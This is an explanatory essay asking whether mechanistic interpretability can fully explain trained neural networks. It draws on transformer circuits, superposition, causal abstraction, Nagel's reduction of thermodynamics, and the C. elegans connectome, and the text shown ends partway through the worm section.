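# Can mechanistic interpretability give complete and integrated explanations of trained neural networks?

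## What a complete and integrated explanation of a network would be

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of artificial intelligence research that tries to explain what a trained neural network does by finding the parts and operations inside it. A neural network is a large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on numbers that an automatic procedure adjusts, a little at a time, until the function does well on examples. People can then use the network without knowing how it arrives at its answers. Nanda, in *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary*, describes the field's work as going from the learned numbers to algorithms that a human can interpret. Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, set a more demanding goal, which is to specify the network's computation completely, possibly as pseudocode (program steps written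 for human readers). Researchers have explained pieces of many networks, but whether the pieces can add up to a complete account is a harder question, and answering it requires a definition of "complete".

The ambition took its present form in March 2020, when *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) proposed studying the image classifier InceptionV1 the way a biologist studies cells, down to individual neurons and weights. The online journal Distill opened a series of articles around the idea of examining each of the classifier's roughly 10,000 neurons and its connections. Olah (2022), in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, later compared this work to decompiling a program. A trained network resembles the machine instructions that remain when the source code is missing, and the researcher has to recover something readable from them.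 The comparison is imperfect because, as Olah pointed out in the talk *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, ordinary software had source code before anyone compiled it, whereas training goes straight from an objective to the finished weights. A readable version of the network is therefore not guaranteed to exist, and Google DeepMind's change of aim in 2025 set off a dispute over whether to keep looking for one.

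### One small transformer and one word

Most current language models are transformers, a type of network that reads a text and predicts what comes next. A very small one might have a vocabulary of 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). After the text "Mrs Obama arrived with Barack", a good prediction for the next token is "Obama". *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stages between the text and the prediction.

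The network first turns each token into a list of numbers, say 64 of them, by looking it up in a table called the embedding. The entries of that table are weights, also called parameters. Weights are numbers fixed by training, and together with the architecture (the layout of the network) they determine what the network computes. Activations are the numbers the network computes on the way from a particular text to its output, so they change from text to text while the weights stay the same.

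The list of 64 numbers at each position in the text is then the starting value of a running sum called the residual stream. Each later layer reads from the stream and adds its result to it, while the stream itself does no processing.

Attention heads move information between positions. If x_j is the stream at position j, a head computes v_j = W_V x_j, combines the results into r_i = Σ_j A_ij v_j, and adds W_O r_i to the stream at position i. W_V and W_O are tables of weights, and A_ij is how much position i takes from position j. The head computes A from other weights, so different weights determine where it takes information from and what information it moves. In the example, a head might take information from the earlier "Obama" and write something at "Barack" that makes a second "Obama" more likely.

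The neurons come after the heads. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of the 64 numbers in the stream, replaces a negative result with zero, multiplies a fixed list of numbers by the result, and adds that list to the stream. The small network has four heads and 256 neurons. A last table, the unembedding, turns the final stream into one score per token, called a logit. Higher logits mean higher probabilities. With these sizes, the network has about 690,000 weights.

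Because the stream is a sum, the logit for "Obama" splits into separate contributions, although real transformers usually include a rescaling step that complicates this a little. One contribution skips the layers and runs from the embedding of "Barack" to the unembedding. It can reflect only which token tends to follow which, as in Elhage and colleagues' example of "Barack" followed by "Obama". The copying head adds another contribution.

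None of this exists before training, when the weights are random. The training loss measures how badly the network predicts. At each position, it is minus the logarithm of the probability the network gave to the token that came next. If that token is "Obama", a probability of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11, and a probability of 0.1 gives a loss of 2.3. Training adjusts all the weights slightly in a direction that lowers the average loss, and repeats this a great many times. A head that copies names develops through these adjustments, without anyone designing it.

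To test whether such a head matters, researchers use ablation. They remove a part, or replace its activation with a reference value such as its average over other texts, and see what changes. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) includes a similar test in its definition of a representation, which requires that removing the information make the network perform worse. Ablation can mislead, though, when more than one part can produce the same output. In the example, both the direct route and the copying head promote "Obama". If either is enough to make it the top prediction, removing one leaves the predicted word unchanged, and a careless experimenter could wrongly conclude that the removed part did nothing.

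The two routes together would make up a circuit, a subset of a network's parts and connections that researchers believe produces one behaviour. Circuit completeness is a narrow kind of completeness, and a circuit has it when it contains every part that the network uses for that behaviour. Such a circuit could still leave almost all of the 690,000 weights unexplained.

Besides naming the parts, explaining a network requires working out what the numbers passing between them represent. In the 2020 slides *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, Olah insisted that weights make sense only to someone who already understands the neurons they connect. The usual unit of meaning is the feature, a property of the input that a network represents, usually as a direction in its activations. For example, "this token is a politician's first name" might correspond to a pattern across all 64 numbers rather than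 to any single one. This definition is looser than one would like, and Bereska and Gavves call the notion of a feature central yet elusive.

Features would be easier to find if each had its own neuron, but one neuron in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. The leading explanation is superposition, which *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) defines as the storage of more features than there are dimensions. For example, two dimensions can hold five features if each feature is represented by an arrow of length one from the same point, with the arrows 72 degrees apart. A feature is read by projecting the activation onto its arrow. When only feature 1 is present, it reads 1, its two neighbours read 0.31 and the other two read −0.81. Subtracting 0.31 from every reading and setting negative results to zero leaves only feature 1. But when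 features 1 and 3 occur together, each reads 0.19, while feature 2, which lies between them and is absent, reads 0.62. The packing therefore works only when features are sparse, meaning that they are rarely present at the same time.

Superposition makes individual weights hard to interpret. Olah and colleagues observe that if a neuron with five meanings feeds another neuron with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 connections.

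### Known weights, missing understanding

Ayonrinde and Jaburi observe that researchers know a network's whole architecture and every weight, can compute its output for any input, and can intervene anywhere with arbitrary precision, yet still don't understand it. A physicist in the same position would know every particle and be able to move each atom at will. Natural scientists usually start from observed phenomena and look for the mathematics that describes them, whereas interpretability researchers already have the mathematics and run experiments to make sense of it.

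An explanation answers a "why" question, and on Ayonrinde and Jaburi's view it does so by compressing, which means picking out regularities from which a person can recover what was observed and predict new cases. They use the term "straightforward explanation" for a record of every step the network performs on one input, which is close to treating the weights themselves as the explanation. Such a trace always exists, and it is even a formal proof that this input leads to this output. For the small transformer, it would contain several hundred thousand multiplications and end in a high score for "Obama". Someone who read all of it still couldn't tell what would have happened if the sentence had begun with "Mrs Smith" without running the network again. The trace also wouldn't separate the few steps that mattered from the many that hardly did.

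The reply also suggests that parts of a network may have no short description. A purely random series has no regularities, so no description of it is shorter than the series itself. Similarly, no rule derives "Obama" from "Barack", so a network that stores thousands of such pairs may allow no account of them much shorter than the list of pairs. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that their field rests on the conjecture that humans can understand all, or at least most, of what is important to the behaviour of such systems. They call this the Principle of Explanatory Optimism, and they offer no argument that it is true.

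### Four measures of completeness

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) defines understanding a network as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to reach other practical goals. This definition is sensible, but it combines several criteria, and an account of a network can do well on some while failing on others. We can use four measures to assess these criteria separately.

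Coverage of inputs is the share of possible inputs for which the explanation holds. A local explanation holds for a single input or a narrow set of them, such as sentences that end in "Barack", while a global explanation holds for every input in a stated range. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) treats this distinction as one of the main divisions among explanation methods in general. There are too many inputs to reach a global explanation by explaining them one at a time. The small transformer, for example, can receive about 10^37 different texts of ten tokens. Olah hopes that the weights provide a way around this problem, as a finite description that covers all the inputs at once.

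Coverage of weights is the share of a network's weights that the explanation either gives a role or shows to have no role worth mentioning. Listing a weight's value without explaining what the weight does doesn't count toward coverage.

Residual error is the part of the network's behaviour or activations that the explanation leaves out. An explanation can predict the behaviour fully and still be wrong about the activations. Similarly, two programs may both sort every list correctly, one by inserting items one at a time and the other by merging sorted halves. A description of the first would predict all the outputs of the second but be wrong about how it works. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation matches what the network computes. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call it behavioural faithfulness when only the outputs have to match, and explanatory faithfulness when the intermediate steps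 have to match as well.

Compression is how much shorter or simpler the explanation is than the list of weights.

A lookup table that records the network's output for each of the 10^37 texts covers every input in that range and never mispredicts. But it assigns no role to any weight, omits every intermediate activation, and is more than 10^31 times as long as the list of weights. The and explanation "the network predicts a likely next word" is very short and applies to every text, but it doesn't single out "Obama" or any other word, so it leaves nearly everything as residual error. A more specific explanation, "after 'Barack' comes 'Obama'", removes that error but applies to almost none of the inputs.

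A list of a network's weights covers all inputs and leaves nothing out. Its only faults are that it compresses nothing and doesn't show what any weight does. Zipping the file would compress it but wouldn't help a reader understand the network, a point Ayonrinde and Jaburi make about zip files in general. So compression improves an explanation only when a person can follow the shorter version.

Some trade-off between compression and residual error is probably unavoidable, and how much error is acceptable depends on the use. Ayonrinde and Jaburi quote Vaintrob's maxim that one can interpret a network only at a given scale of precision, and they add that someone also has to choose the metric. Someone who wants a guarantee about a safety-critical system needs a far smaller residual error than someone who wants to adjust a chatbot's tone. A complete account therefore scores well on all four measures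 at a stated precision, which is a demanding standard that accounts can meet to different degrees.

### Two kinds of integration

An account could score well on each measure and still be a collection of separate findings. Suppose one team studies sentences about people and describes the copying head as a part that repeats surnames, while another studies recipes and finds that the same head repeats the names of ingredients. Each description is correct for the text that team studied, but we couldn't tell from the two together which job the head would do in a recipe named after a person. Integration across behaviours means combining explanations of a network's different behaviours into one consistent account. Here, that account might be that the head attends to an earlier token that often follows the present one and raises that token's score. Olah and colleagues bet in 2020 that, with enough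 effort, statements about a whole model's behaviour could be broken down into statements about circuits. Five years later, Kowalska and Kwaśnicka judged that each of the field's usual tasks, such as locating features and discovering circuits, provides part of an explanation but not a holistic understanding.

Integration across levels means connecting descriptions of the same network in terms of weights, circuits, algorithm and behaviour. In 1982 the neuroscientist David Marr proposed a similar set of levels, from the goal of a computation, through the algorithm, to the physical implementation. For the small transformer, the behaviour is the prediction of "Obama", the algorithm is "find an earlier token that often follows this one and copy it", and the circuit is one head with the embedding and unembedding. The claim that the head copies can be checked against the weights. The product W_U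 W_O W_V W_E, where W_E is the embedding and W_U the unembedding, is a table of the head's direct effect on the score of every token when it attends to any given token. If the head copies, the entries that link each token to itself should be large and positive.

Explaining a network at one level doesn't ensure that it can be explained at the next. Ayonrinde and Jaburi warn that it may be difficult or even impossible to turn low-level explanations into higher-level ones. They compare this to the open question of whether the laws of thermodynamics follow from those of particle physics. In philosophy of science, reduction means deriving or explaining one theory by means of another, and bridge laws are the statements that connect the terms of the two theories.

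## How temperature was reduced to molecular motion, and what reduction requires

Philosophers of science still start from the account of reduction that Ernest Nagel gave in *The Structure of Science* (1961). He defined reduction as the explanation of one theory, or of a set of experimental laws, by a theory usually developed for a different subject. Some reductions are straightforward because both sides use the same concepts, as when Newton's mechanics absorbed Galileo's laws of falling bodies. Nagel was more interested in cases where the reduced theory uses a term that the reducing theory lacks. His main example was thermodynamics, the study of heat. In the nineteenth century, Maxwell and Boltzmann derived parts of it from assumptions about moving molecules. Thermodynamics has laws about temperature, but the mechanics of molecules deals only with masses, positions, speeds and forces.

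Nagel describes how confusing such a reduction can be. Someone who learned the word "temperature" by using a mercury thermometer knows what it means for a glass of milk to be at 10 °C. If she hears that some substance melts at 15,000 degrees, she may call the claim meaningless, because mercury turns to vapour just above 350 °C. Learning a little physics removes that difficulty, since temperature also affects other things, such as electrical resistance. But then she reads that the temperature of a gas is the mean kinetic energy (energy of motion) of its molecules, and that no single molecule has a temperature. She may now wonder whether the warmth of the milk was ever real. Nagel thought people draw such conclusions because they haven't looked closely at what a reduction has to establish.

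### From molecules to the gas law

Nagel set two formal conditions for reduction, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intertheory Relations in Physics* calls connectability and derivability. Connectability means that bridge laws link every term found only in the reduced theory to terms of the reducing theory. Derivability means that the laws of the reduced theory follow logically from the reducing theory, the bridge laws and any auxiliary assumptions.

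The law to derive is the ideal gas law, pV = NkT, where p is the pressure of a gas, V its volume, N the number of molecules, T the temperature in kelvins and k Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. Thermodynamics uses only the product Nk, which is fixed for a given amount of gas, so experimenters could establish the law without believing in molecules.

Now take N molecules of mass m in a cubic box with sides of length L. A molecule that hits a wall at speed v_x bounces back at the same speed, so its momentum changes by 2mv_x. It has to travel a distance of 2L before it hits that wall again, which takes 2L/v_x seconds. Dividing the change in momentum by the time gives an average force of mv_x²/L, and dividing that by the area of the wall gives a pressure of mv_x²/V. For all N molecules together, p = Nm⟨v_x²⟩/V, where the angle brackets mean an average over molecules. If the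 molecules move equally in all directions, ⟨v_x²⟩ is one third of ⟨v²⟩. Writing u for the mean kinetic energy ½m⟨v²⟩, we get

pV = (2/3)Nu.

This equation contains no temperature. Comparing it with pV = NkT suggests that (2/3)u = kT, or

u = (3/2)kT.

That is the bridge law. Combining it with the mechanical equation gives the gas law in one line of algebra. At 10 °C (283 kelvins), the bridge law gives a mean kinetic energy of about 5.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules per molecule.

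The derivation depends on several idealisations, or deliberately false assumptions. Nagel assumes that the molecules and the container walls are perfectly elastic, and that the molecules are spheres of equal mass and volume, tiny compared with the distances between them, which exert forces on one another only when they collide. Since nobody can find out where each molecule is, physicists add a statistical assumption about the molecules' positions and momenta, which lets us say that they move equally in all directions. Real molecules attract one another and take up room, so real gases depart from the law at high pressure. The derived law is therefore exact for an imaginary gas and approximately true of real gases at low density.

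The bridge law can look like a trick, because we found it by comparing two equations and then used it to derive one from the other. *The Reduction of Theories*, Anderson's seminar slides on Nagel's chapter, explains how Nagel dealt with this. Nagel thought the law could be either a convention or a factual hypothesis, depending on how one presents the theory. It isn't true by the meaning of its words, since "temperature" in thermodynamics implies nothing about molecules. Physicists can't measure the energy of molecules directly, so they may stipulate that it is proportional to temperature in order to test the rest of the theory. But they can also treat the law as a factual hypothesis, because there are indirect ways to find the energy without a thermometer. The factual reading is more informative, since it implies, for example, that nitrogen molecules at 10 °C typically move at about 500 metres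 per second, which an experimenter can check by timing molecules in a beam.

The formal conditions are not enough for reduction. Kuipers, in *The Reduction of Phenomenological to Kinetic Thermostatics*, points out that the same bridge law, u = (3/2)kT, also permits a "reduction" in the opposite direction, since we can derive pV = (2/3)Nu from pV = NkT just as easily. So derivability doesn't establish which theory is more basic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Reduction* adds that, by the formal conditions alone, every theory reduces to itself and any theory reduces to an inconsistent one. Nagel also had informal conditions to rule out trivial cases. Scientists should have good evidence for the bridge laws instead of choosing them arbitrarily, and the reducing theory should help to correct or extend the reduced one.

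### Objections and repairs

Even Galileo's law doesn't strictly follow from Newton's theory. Galileo took the acceleration of a falling body near the ground to be constant, but in Newton's theory it depends on the distance from the centre of the Earth. A body that falls one kilometre accelerates about 0.03 per cent more at the bottom than at the top. The law therefore contradicts the theory, and a consistent theory can't entail a law that contradicts it. In 1970 Nagel replied that the auxiliary assumptions can include approximations.

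Kenneth Schaffner had already proposed a more thorough repair in 1967. On his account, scientists derive a corrected version of the old theory. The corrected version has to closely resemble the original, predict better in almost all cases, and explain why the original was wrong and why it worked as well as it did. In Schaffner's example from optics, Arnold Sommerfeld used Maxwell's equations of electromagnetism to modify Fresnel's older laws of reflection and refraction, and the modified laws gave very similar predictions. This is a sensible account of what physicists do, but someone still has to decide how close the resemblance must be. Researchers face the same decision when they choose how much residual error to tolerate in an explanation of a network.

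Paul Feyerabend objected to the bridge laws themselves. In 1962 he argued that a scientific term, even one for something people observe, takes its meaning from the theory in which it occurs. "Temperature" would then mean one thing in thermodynamics and another in the theory of molecules, so a law derived about temperature in the molecular sense wouldn't be the law to be explained. Nagel criticized this view of meaning in 1970. His 1961 account also partly avoids the objection because, as Anderson stresses, Nagel refused to redefine temperature as molecular energy. The bridge law has to connect molecular energy with temperature in the old sense, which requires the two to vary together but doesn't require the terms to share a meaning. Feyerabend's warning still applies to anyone who changes the meaning of a term halfway through a reduction. An interpretability researcher could do this by labelling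 a direction in a network's activations "negation" and then counting any text that activates it as negation.

Multiple realisation is probably the most damaging objection to Nagelian reduction. Hilary Putnam raised it in 1967, and Jerry Fodor used it against Nagel's account in 1974. Humans and octopuses can both feel pain, presumably through different states of very different brains. A bridge law that identified pain with one type of human brain state would therefore be false of octopuses. The problem also affects Nagel's own example, temperature. Lawrence Sklar has argued that temperature is multiply realisable, and the light inside a hot oven has a temperature although it contains no molecules.

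Some philosophers reply that pain is identical to a long disjunction, such as this human state or that octopus state or some other state. The disjunction might be infinitely long, and it is no simpler than a list of the cases. David Lewis and Jaegwon Kim gave a better reply, that reductions can be local. Human pain may reduce to one type of neural state, octopus pain to another and lizard pain to a third. Likewise, u = (3/2)kT can be the right bridge law for a gas even if light needs a different one. But local reduction splits a general law about pain into a law for each species, and none of the separate reductions explains why the species resemble one another.

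Robert Batterman has made a similar argument about physics since 2000. If we heat a liquid and its vapour together in a closed container, the difference between their densities shrinks until it vanishes at the critical temperature. Near that temperature, the difference is roughly proportional to the cube root of the number of degrees remaining, even in fluids made of quite different molecules. Some magnets lose their magnetisation in the same way. Physicists call this universality. Batterman argues that deriving each substance's behaviour from its own molecules doesn't explain why such different substances behave alike.

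Statistical mechanics makes these transitions perfectly sharp only as the number of particles goes to infinity, but every real sample has finitely many. Relaxing the idealisations in the derivation of the gas law gives a slightly different law, whereas dropping the infinite limit here removes the sharp transition from the mathematics. Alexander Franklin defended a reductive explanation of universality against Batterman in 2019, and the matter isn't settled. But Batterman is surely right that explaining each system is a different task from explaining what they have in common, so someone could explain every system without having started on what they share.

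### Bridge laws for a network

In a trained network, derivability is easy to achieve, because the outputs follow from the weights by arithmetic, with no idealisation beyond the rounding of numbers. Most of the difficulty lies in the bridge laws, because terms such as "copies a name" do not occur in the arithmetic. An explanation in those terms needs statements about which activations count as the name and which operations count as copying.

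Causal abstraction is the most developed attempt to say what such a bridge law should look like. Sander Beckers and Joseph Halpern defined it in 2019, and Atticus Geiger and colleagues adapted it to neural networks. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) describes the theory and then criticises it. The researcher writes down an algorithm as a set of variables, each computed from earlier ones, and proposes a map from the network's activations to values of those variables. For the algorithm to be an abstraction of the network, the map has to respect interventions. If we change the activations that stand for a variable, the network must then do what the algorithm does when we change that variable. This requirement is stricter than the one Nagel set for a bridge law. It covers states of the network that no ordinary input would produce, so two quantities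 that merely happen to occur together wouldn't meet it.

Suppose a network adds three numbers, and we hypothesize that it computes (a+b)+c, holding the intermediate result a+b in some part of the network. We can test this with an interchange intervention. We run the network on a base input (1, 2, 3), which gives 6, and on a source input (4, 5, 6), recording the source activations in the part that supposedly holds a+b. Then we run the base input again but replace that part's activations with the recorded ones. If the hypothesis is right, this sets a+b to 9 while c stays at 3, so the network should output 12, even though neither input has that sum.

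A result of 12 does not show whether the part holds a+b, a+c or b+c. Each source number is 3 larger than the base number it replaces, so transferring any two of them raises the sum from 6 to 12. A source of 4, 6, 8 separates the possibilities, because the output should be 13 if the part holds a+b, 14 if it holds a+c and 15 if it holds b+c. Researchers therefore need many pairs of inputs, chosen to distinguish between rival hypotheses.

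A network may also compute a+b without any single neuron holding it. For example, a layer could have two neurons with activations (a+b)+c and (a+b)−c, where the first activation is the output. The base input 1, 2, 3 gives activations of 6 and 0, and the source input 4, 5, 6 gives 15 and 3. Replacing the first neuron's activation changes the output to 15, and replacing the second leaves it at 6. Neither is the predicted 12, so someone who tests neurons separately would conclude that the network doesn't compute a+b. However, half the sum of the two activations is a+b, and half their difference is c. We can convert the activations into these two quantities, replace a+b with its source value, 9, and convert back. The first neuron's activation is then 12, as predicted.

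The conversion in this example is an alignment map, and it is linear because it only adds, subtracts and halves. In a real network nobody knows the right map in advance, so Geiger and colleagues proposed finding it by training, a method they call distributed alignment search. The procedure keeps the network's weights fixed and adjusts the map until interventions on the network give the outputs that the proposed algorithm predicts. The share of correct predictions on interventions not used in training is the interchange intervention accuracy, which measures how faithful the algorithm is to the network's computation. As with the gas, the procedure picks the bridge law that makes the derivation succeed, so success means little unless the bridge law also holds in cases that weren't used to choose it.

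### What an unrestricted map can match

Geiger and colleagues searched only for linear maps, but the definition of causal abstraction does not require the maps to be linear. Sutter and colleagues prove, under five assumptions, that if any invertible map is allowed, every algorithm for a task is an abstraction of every network that solves the task.

The theorem assumes that the possible inputs are countable, as texts are, and that no two inputs produce the same activations in any layer, so every layer preserves all the information about the input. The paper shows that this second condition is almost certain to hold for a transformer with random weights, if we ignore rounding. For each possible output, every layer must also have some activations that lead to it. This can fail in theory, although language models seem to satisfy it in practice. The network also needs enough neurons in the right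 order to match the steps of the algorithm, and it must solve the task. The theorem covers the interventions researchers use in practice, where the replacement values come from other inputs or from earlier interventions.

The proof is an existence proof. Roughly, if every input has its own activations, a sufficiently complicated map can identify the input from them and store the value of any variable in the algorithm. After the researcher replaces that value, the map can convert the result back into activations that lead to the output the algorithm predicts, whatever the network was doing in between. The theorem does not apply to the two-neuron layer from the addition example, because the inputs 1, 2, 3 and 2, 1, 3 give it the same activations, so no map could find b+c there.

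A map that exists in principle might be impossible to learn, so Sutter and colleagues tried to train some. They compared maps that leave the neurons as they are, linear maps, and non-linear maps made from small invertible neural networks. In the first task, a network receives four short lists of numbers and decides whether the answer to "are the first two equal?" is the same as the answer to "are the last two equal?". They trained a network with three layers of 16 neurons until it was right more than 99 per cent of the time. One candidate algorithm computes both equalities and then compares them. With linear maps, the accuracy for this algorithm dropped substantially in the third layer, as Geiger and colleagues had also found. With non-linear maps, it was close to perfect in every layer, so where the network appeared to store the two answers depended on the kind of map. The most complex maps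 reached over 80 per cent even on an untrained network with random weights.

The match failed for another candidate algorithm, which copies the first list and works out the answer in one step. Its accuracy stayed around 50 per cent with every kind of map. Sutter and colleagues suspect that their non-linear map was too small to extract the whole list, because further experiments indicated that the information was present.

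The other main experiment used Pythia, a family of language models, in sizes from 31 million to 410 million weights. Given "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", the model should continue with "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the first or the second name begins the second clause, and it outputs the other name. Only the models with 160 million and 410 million weights learned the task, yet non-linear maps aligned the algorithm with models of every size. The match was perfect when the models had random weights. An untrained model can't do the task, so the map must have learned it.

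The 410-million-weight model began to solve the task only after about 3,000 training steps. A non-linear map with eight layers matched it almost perfectly at every stage, even before training began. The linear map's accuracy rose with the model's own ability and approached a perfect match only at the end of training. Sutter and colleagues share the intuition that linear maps detect what the model has learned and complex ones don't, but they say they can't justify it formally. The linear map also sometimes scored higher than the model, so even a linear map may learn part of the task.

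They leave the remedy to the researcher's judgement in each case. A researcher with reason to think that a network encodes the relevant features linearly can restrict the search to linear maps. Otherwise, the researcher has to weigh a map's accuracy against its complexity. Researchers had the same debate about probes, small models trained to read a property from a network's activations. Some proposed measuring how much a probe could memorise by itself, and others how long a description of it would be, but they never agreed on the right balance. The second proposal is attractive for judging completeness because, if the map's length counts towards the explanation's length, a map that amounts to a lookup table scores very badly on compression, however short the algorithm is.

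We could also require a map to work on new kinds of input. When Sutter and colleagues trained a map on one set of names and tested it on entirely different ones, its accuracy was low. This is a good test because it resembles timing molecules in a beam, which checks the bridge law in conditions it wasn't fitted to. Some bad maps will still pass, because the result depends on how different the new inputs are. In the main experiments, maps aligned with random networks generalised to unseen examples of the same kind.

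Carlos Ulises Moulines raised a related problem in 1984, when he criticised accounts of reduction that only compare the mathematical structures of two theories. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he argued that without a relation between the things the theories are about, all that remains is "an ad hoc mathematical relationship between two sets of structures". Causal abstraction was supposed to supply this relation by requiring the algorithm and the network to respond alike to interventions. Sutter and colleagues' theorem shows that this requirement isn't enough when the map between the algorithm and the network is unrestricted. The theorem doesn't rule out causal abstraction with restricted maps, but it means that every such analysis depends on a prior assumption about how networks encode information.

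### The same algorithm in different networks

A version of Fodor's objection applies to neural networks, since different networks can run the same algorithm with different weights and even different architectures. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, propose a way to detect this without first identifying the algorithm. They make variants of each network by altering parts that don't affect the behaviour in question, then compare each variant's activations with those of its original and those of the other network. The score is 1 if the variants resemble each of the two networks more equally often, as expected if the networks share an algorithm, and 0 if they always resemble their own original more.

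They tested the method on networks whose algorithms they had written themselves. The task was to decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each of the numbers from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four of their six algorithms sort the list first, and the other two look for duplicates by counting. They built 100 networks for each algorithm, and all 600 were at least 96 per cent accurate. Networks with the same algorithm had high scores. The average score was 0.43 among the four sorting algorithms but only 0.01 between sorting and counting algorithms. The scores therefore grouped the networks by their internal algorithms, even though the networks behaved in nearly the same way.

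Sun and Toneva then examined the task of finding the right name, as in the example with Juana. Earlier researchers had found that OpenAI's GPT-2 models solve it with one circuit and the Pythia models with another. The scores were consistent with this, averaging 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families but 0.13 between them. However, two of the smaller Pythia models resembled GPT-2 more than expected, and it is unclear why.

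These results fit the local reductions that Lewis and Kim had in mind. A bridge law for "picks the other name" might hold for Pythia models of various sizes but fail for GPT-2. Sun and Toneva hope that a researcher could then explain a small model, such as a Pythia model with 160 million weights, and apply the explanation to a larger one, such as a Pythia model with 2.8 billion, which would save a great deal of work. However, they measure resemblance by how well a linear transformation can turn one network's activations into the other's, so their measure too depends on the assumption that the relevant information is linearly encoded.

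### Which theory is there to reduce?

Physicists had already established the gas law by experiment when Maxwell and Boltzmann set out to explain it, so their explanation had a fixed target. Someone who explains a network usually has no such target. The algorithm "find an earlier token that often follows this one and copy it" is itself a guess about the network, and a researcher who finds a poor match can change the algorithm as well as the map between it and the network. Revising a hypothesis is legitimate, but a match is weaker evidence when both can be adjusted than when the target is an established law.

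Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) argue in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that a theory they call learning mechanics is emerging and will provide established laws for networks. It is mainly about training, which moves a network through the space of possible weights much as forces move an object through space. They want to derive claims about networks from the architecture, the data, the objective and the rule that updates the weights. This is close to Nagel's derivability, and they note that researchers can observe every quantity involved. They think the obstacle is complexity, because the weights interact in nonlinear ways and nobody has a simple description of the data.

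As evidence that such a theory is possible, they cite simplified networks whose training mathematicians can solve exactly, and limits such as infinitely wide layers, which they compare with the infinite number of particles in thermodynamics. They also cite progress in separating the effects of settings such as the size of each training step. The closest counterparts to the gas law are simple empirical laws such as scaling laws, which relate a network's performance to quantities like its size and the amount of data, and which they compare with Boyle's law for gases. They also observe that different networks often develop similar representations, which they liken to the universal behaviour of matter near a critical point. Batterman's argument would apply here too, since reading each network's weights separately wouldn't explain why the networks agree.

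Learning mechanics is a hopeful programme, but it mostly aims to reduce different phenomena from those an interpretability researcher wants to explain. Simon and colleagues seek coarse statistics and say that the theory shouldn't describe everything. A scaling law might predict the small transformer's average loss from its size and training data, but it wouldn't explain why the network predicts "Obama" after "Barack". Simon and colleagues expect mechanistic interpretability to be the biology of deep learning and learning mechanics to be its physics, and they think each will help the other.

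Such help would matter most clearly in choosing an alignment map. Simon and colleagues want their theory to cover the representations inside a network as well as its performance. If a theory of training predicted that networks encode certain variables linearly, researchers would have a reason, independent of the experiment they were about to run, to allow only linear maps for those variables. If it predicted some other encoding, they would know which non-linear maps to try.

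## A worm's nervous system and a microprocessor: full wiring diagrams without full explanations

Neuroscientists have had an almost complete wiring diagram of the nervous system of *Caenorhabditis elegans*, a worm about a millimetre long with 302 neurons, since 1986. John White, Sydney Brenner and two colleagues traced the connections through electron microscope images of very thin slices of the worm. Such a diagram, called a connectome, is the closest thing biologists have to a list of a network's weights, although it doesn't show how strongly the neurons connect. Forty years later, nobody can predict what a worm will do next from the diagram alone.

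Missing data explain part of this. But in 2017 two neuroscientists applied their field's standard methods to a computer chip they knew everything about, and those methods didn't explain the chip either.

### What the worm's diagram predicted

The diagram was most useful for simple reflexes. A worm backs away from a touch on the head and moves forward after a touch on the tail. In 1985 Martin Chalfie and colleagues used the wiring data to trace routes from the touch-sensitive neurons to the motor neurons. They then killed candidate neurons with a laser to see which response disappeared. The method suits this animal because researchers can recognise the same neurons in every worm, and the connections vary little between worms.

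Varshney, Chen and colleagues (2011) pointed out in *Structural Properties of the Caenorhabditis elegans Neuronal Network* that the 1986 diagram had a major gap in the cord of neurons that runs along the worm's belly. They thought a wiring diagram was probably necessary for understanding a nervous system but might not be sufficient. *Connectomes*, a review of the field, lists what modellers have to add to a connectome (a wiring diagram) to simulate a brain. A connectome doesn't show whether a connection excites or inhibits the next neuron, so modellers infer this from the chemical the sending neuron probably releases. They also have to guess a connection's strength from its number of synapses (contact points).

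Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, measured how the worm's neurons affect one another. They held 113 modified worms still, used light to activate one neuron at a time, and recorded calcium, a sign of activity, in neurons throughout the head. This gave them data on 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two thirds of all possible pairs in the head. In 1,310 pairs, or 6 per cent, the second neuron responded consistently enough for them to call the pair functionally connected. Directly wired pairs were more likely to be functionally connected, but a large fraction of them counted as functionally non-connected.

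A signal can also travel through several neurons, so comparing each response only with the direct wiring would have been unfair. Randi and colleagues therefore built a simulation from the connectome, with signs estimated from gene expression and common assumptions about timing, and stimulated each simulated neuron. The simulation predicted the real responses less accurately than using the average response for every pair would have, giving an R² below zero. The researchers then fitted the strengths and signs to the measurements, still allowing only the connections in the diagram. The agreement improved but remained poor.

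One reason is that some of the worm's signals travel outside the wiring. Neurons also release small proteins called neuropeptides, which drift through the surrounding fluid to other cells. For example, a neuron called RID has only a few weak outgoing connections, and the simulation predicted that stimulating it would have no effect on URX, ADL and AWB, but all three neurons responded strongly. In mutants with a defect in releasing neuropeptides, the responses were weak or absent. The three neurons also have receptors for peptides that RID produces. A wider search found 53 pairs of neurons that seem to communicate only in this way, and *The neuropeptidergic connectome of C. elegans* provides a draft map of the whole neuropeptide network.

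The modified worms' neurons may behave differently from those of ordinary worms, since even when free to move the modified worms travelled at only 0.02 to 0.03 millimetres per second, compared with 0.15 for ordinary worms. Wrong assumptions in the simulation could account for some of the mismatch. The RID result is harder to dismiss, because the diagram shows that RID has no strong route to those three neurons.

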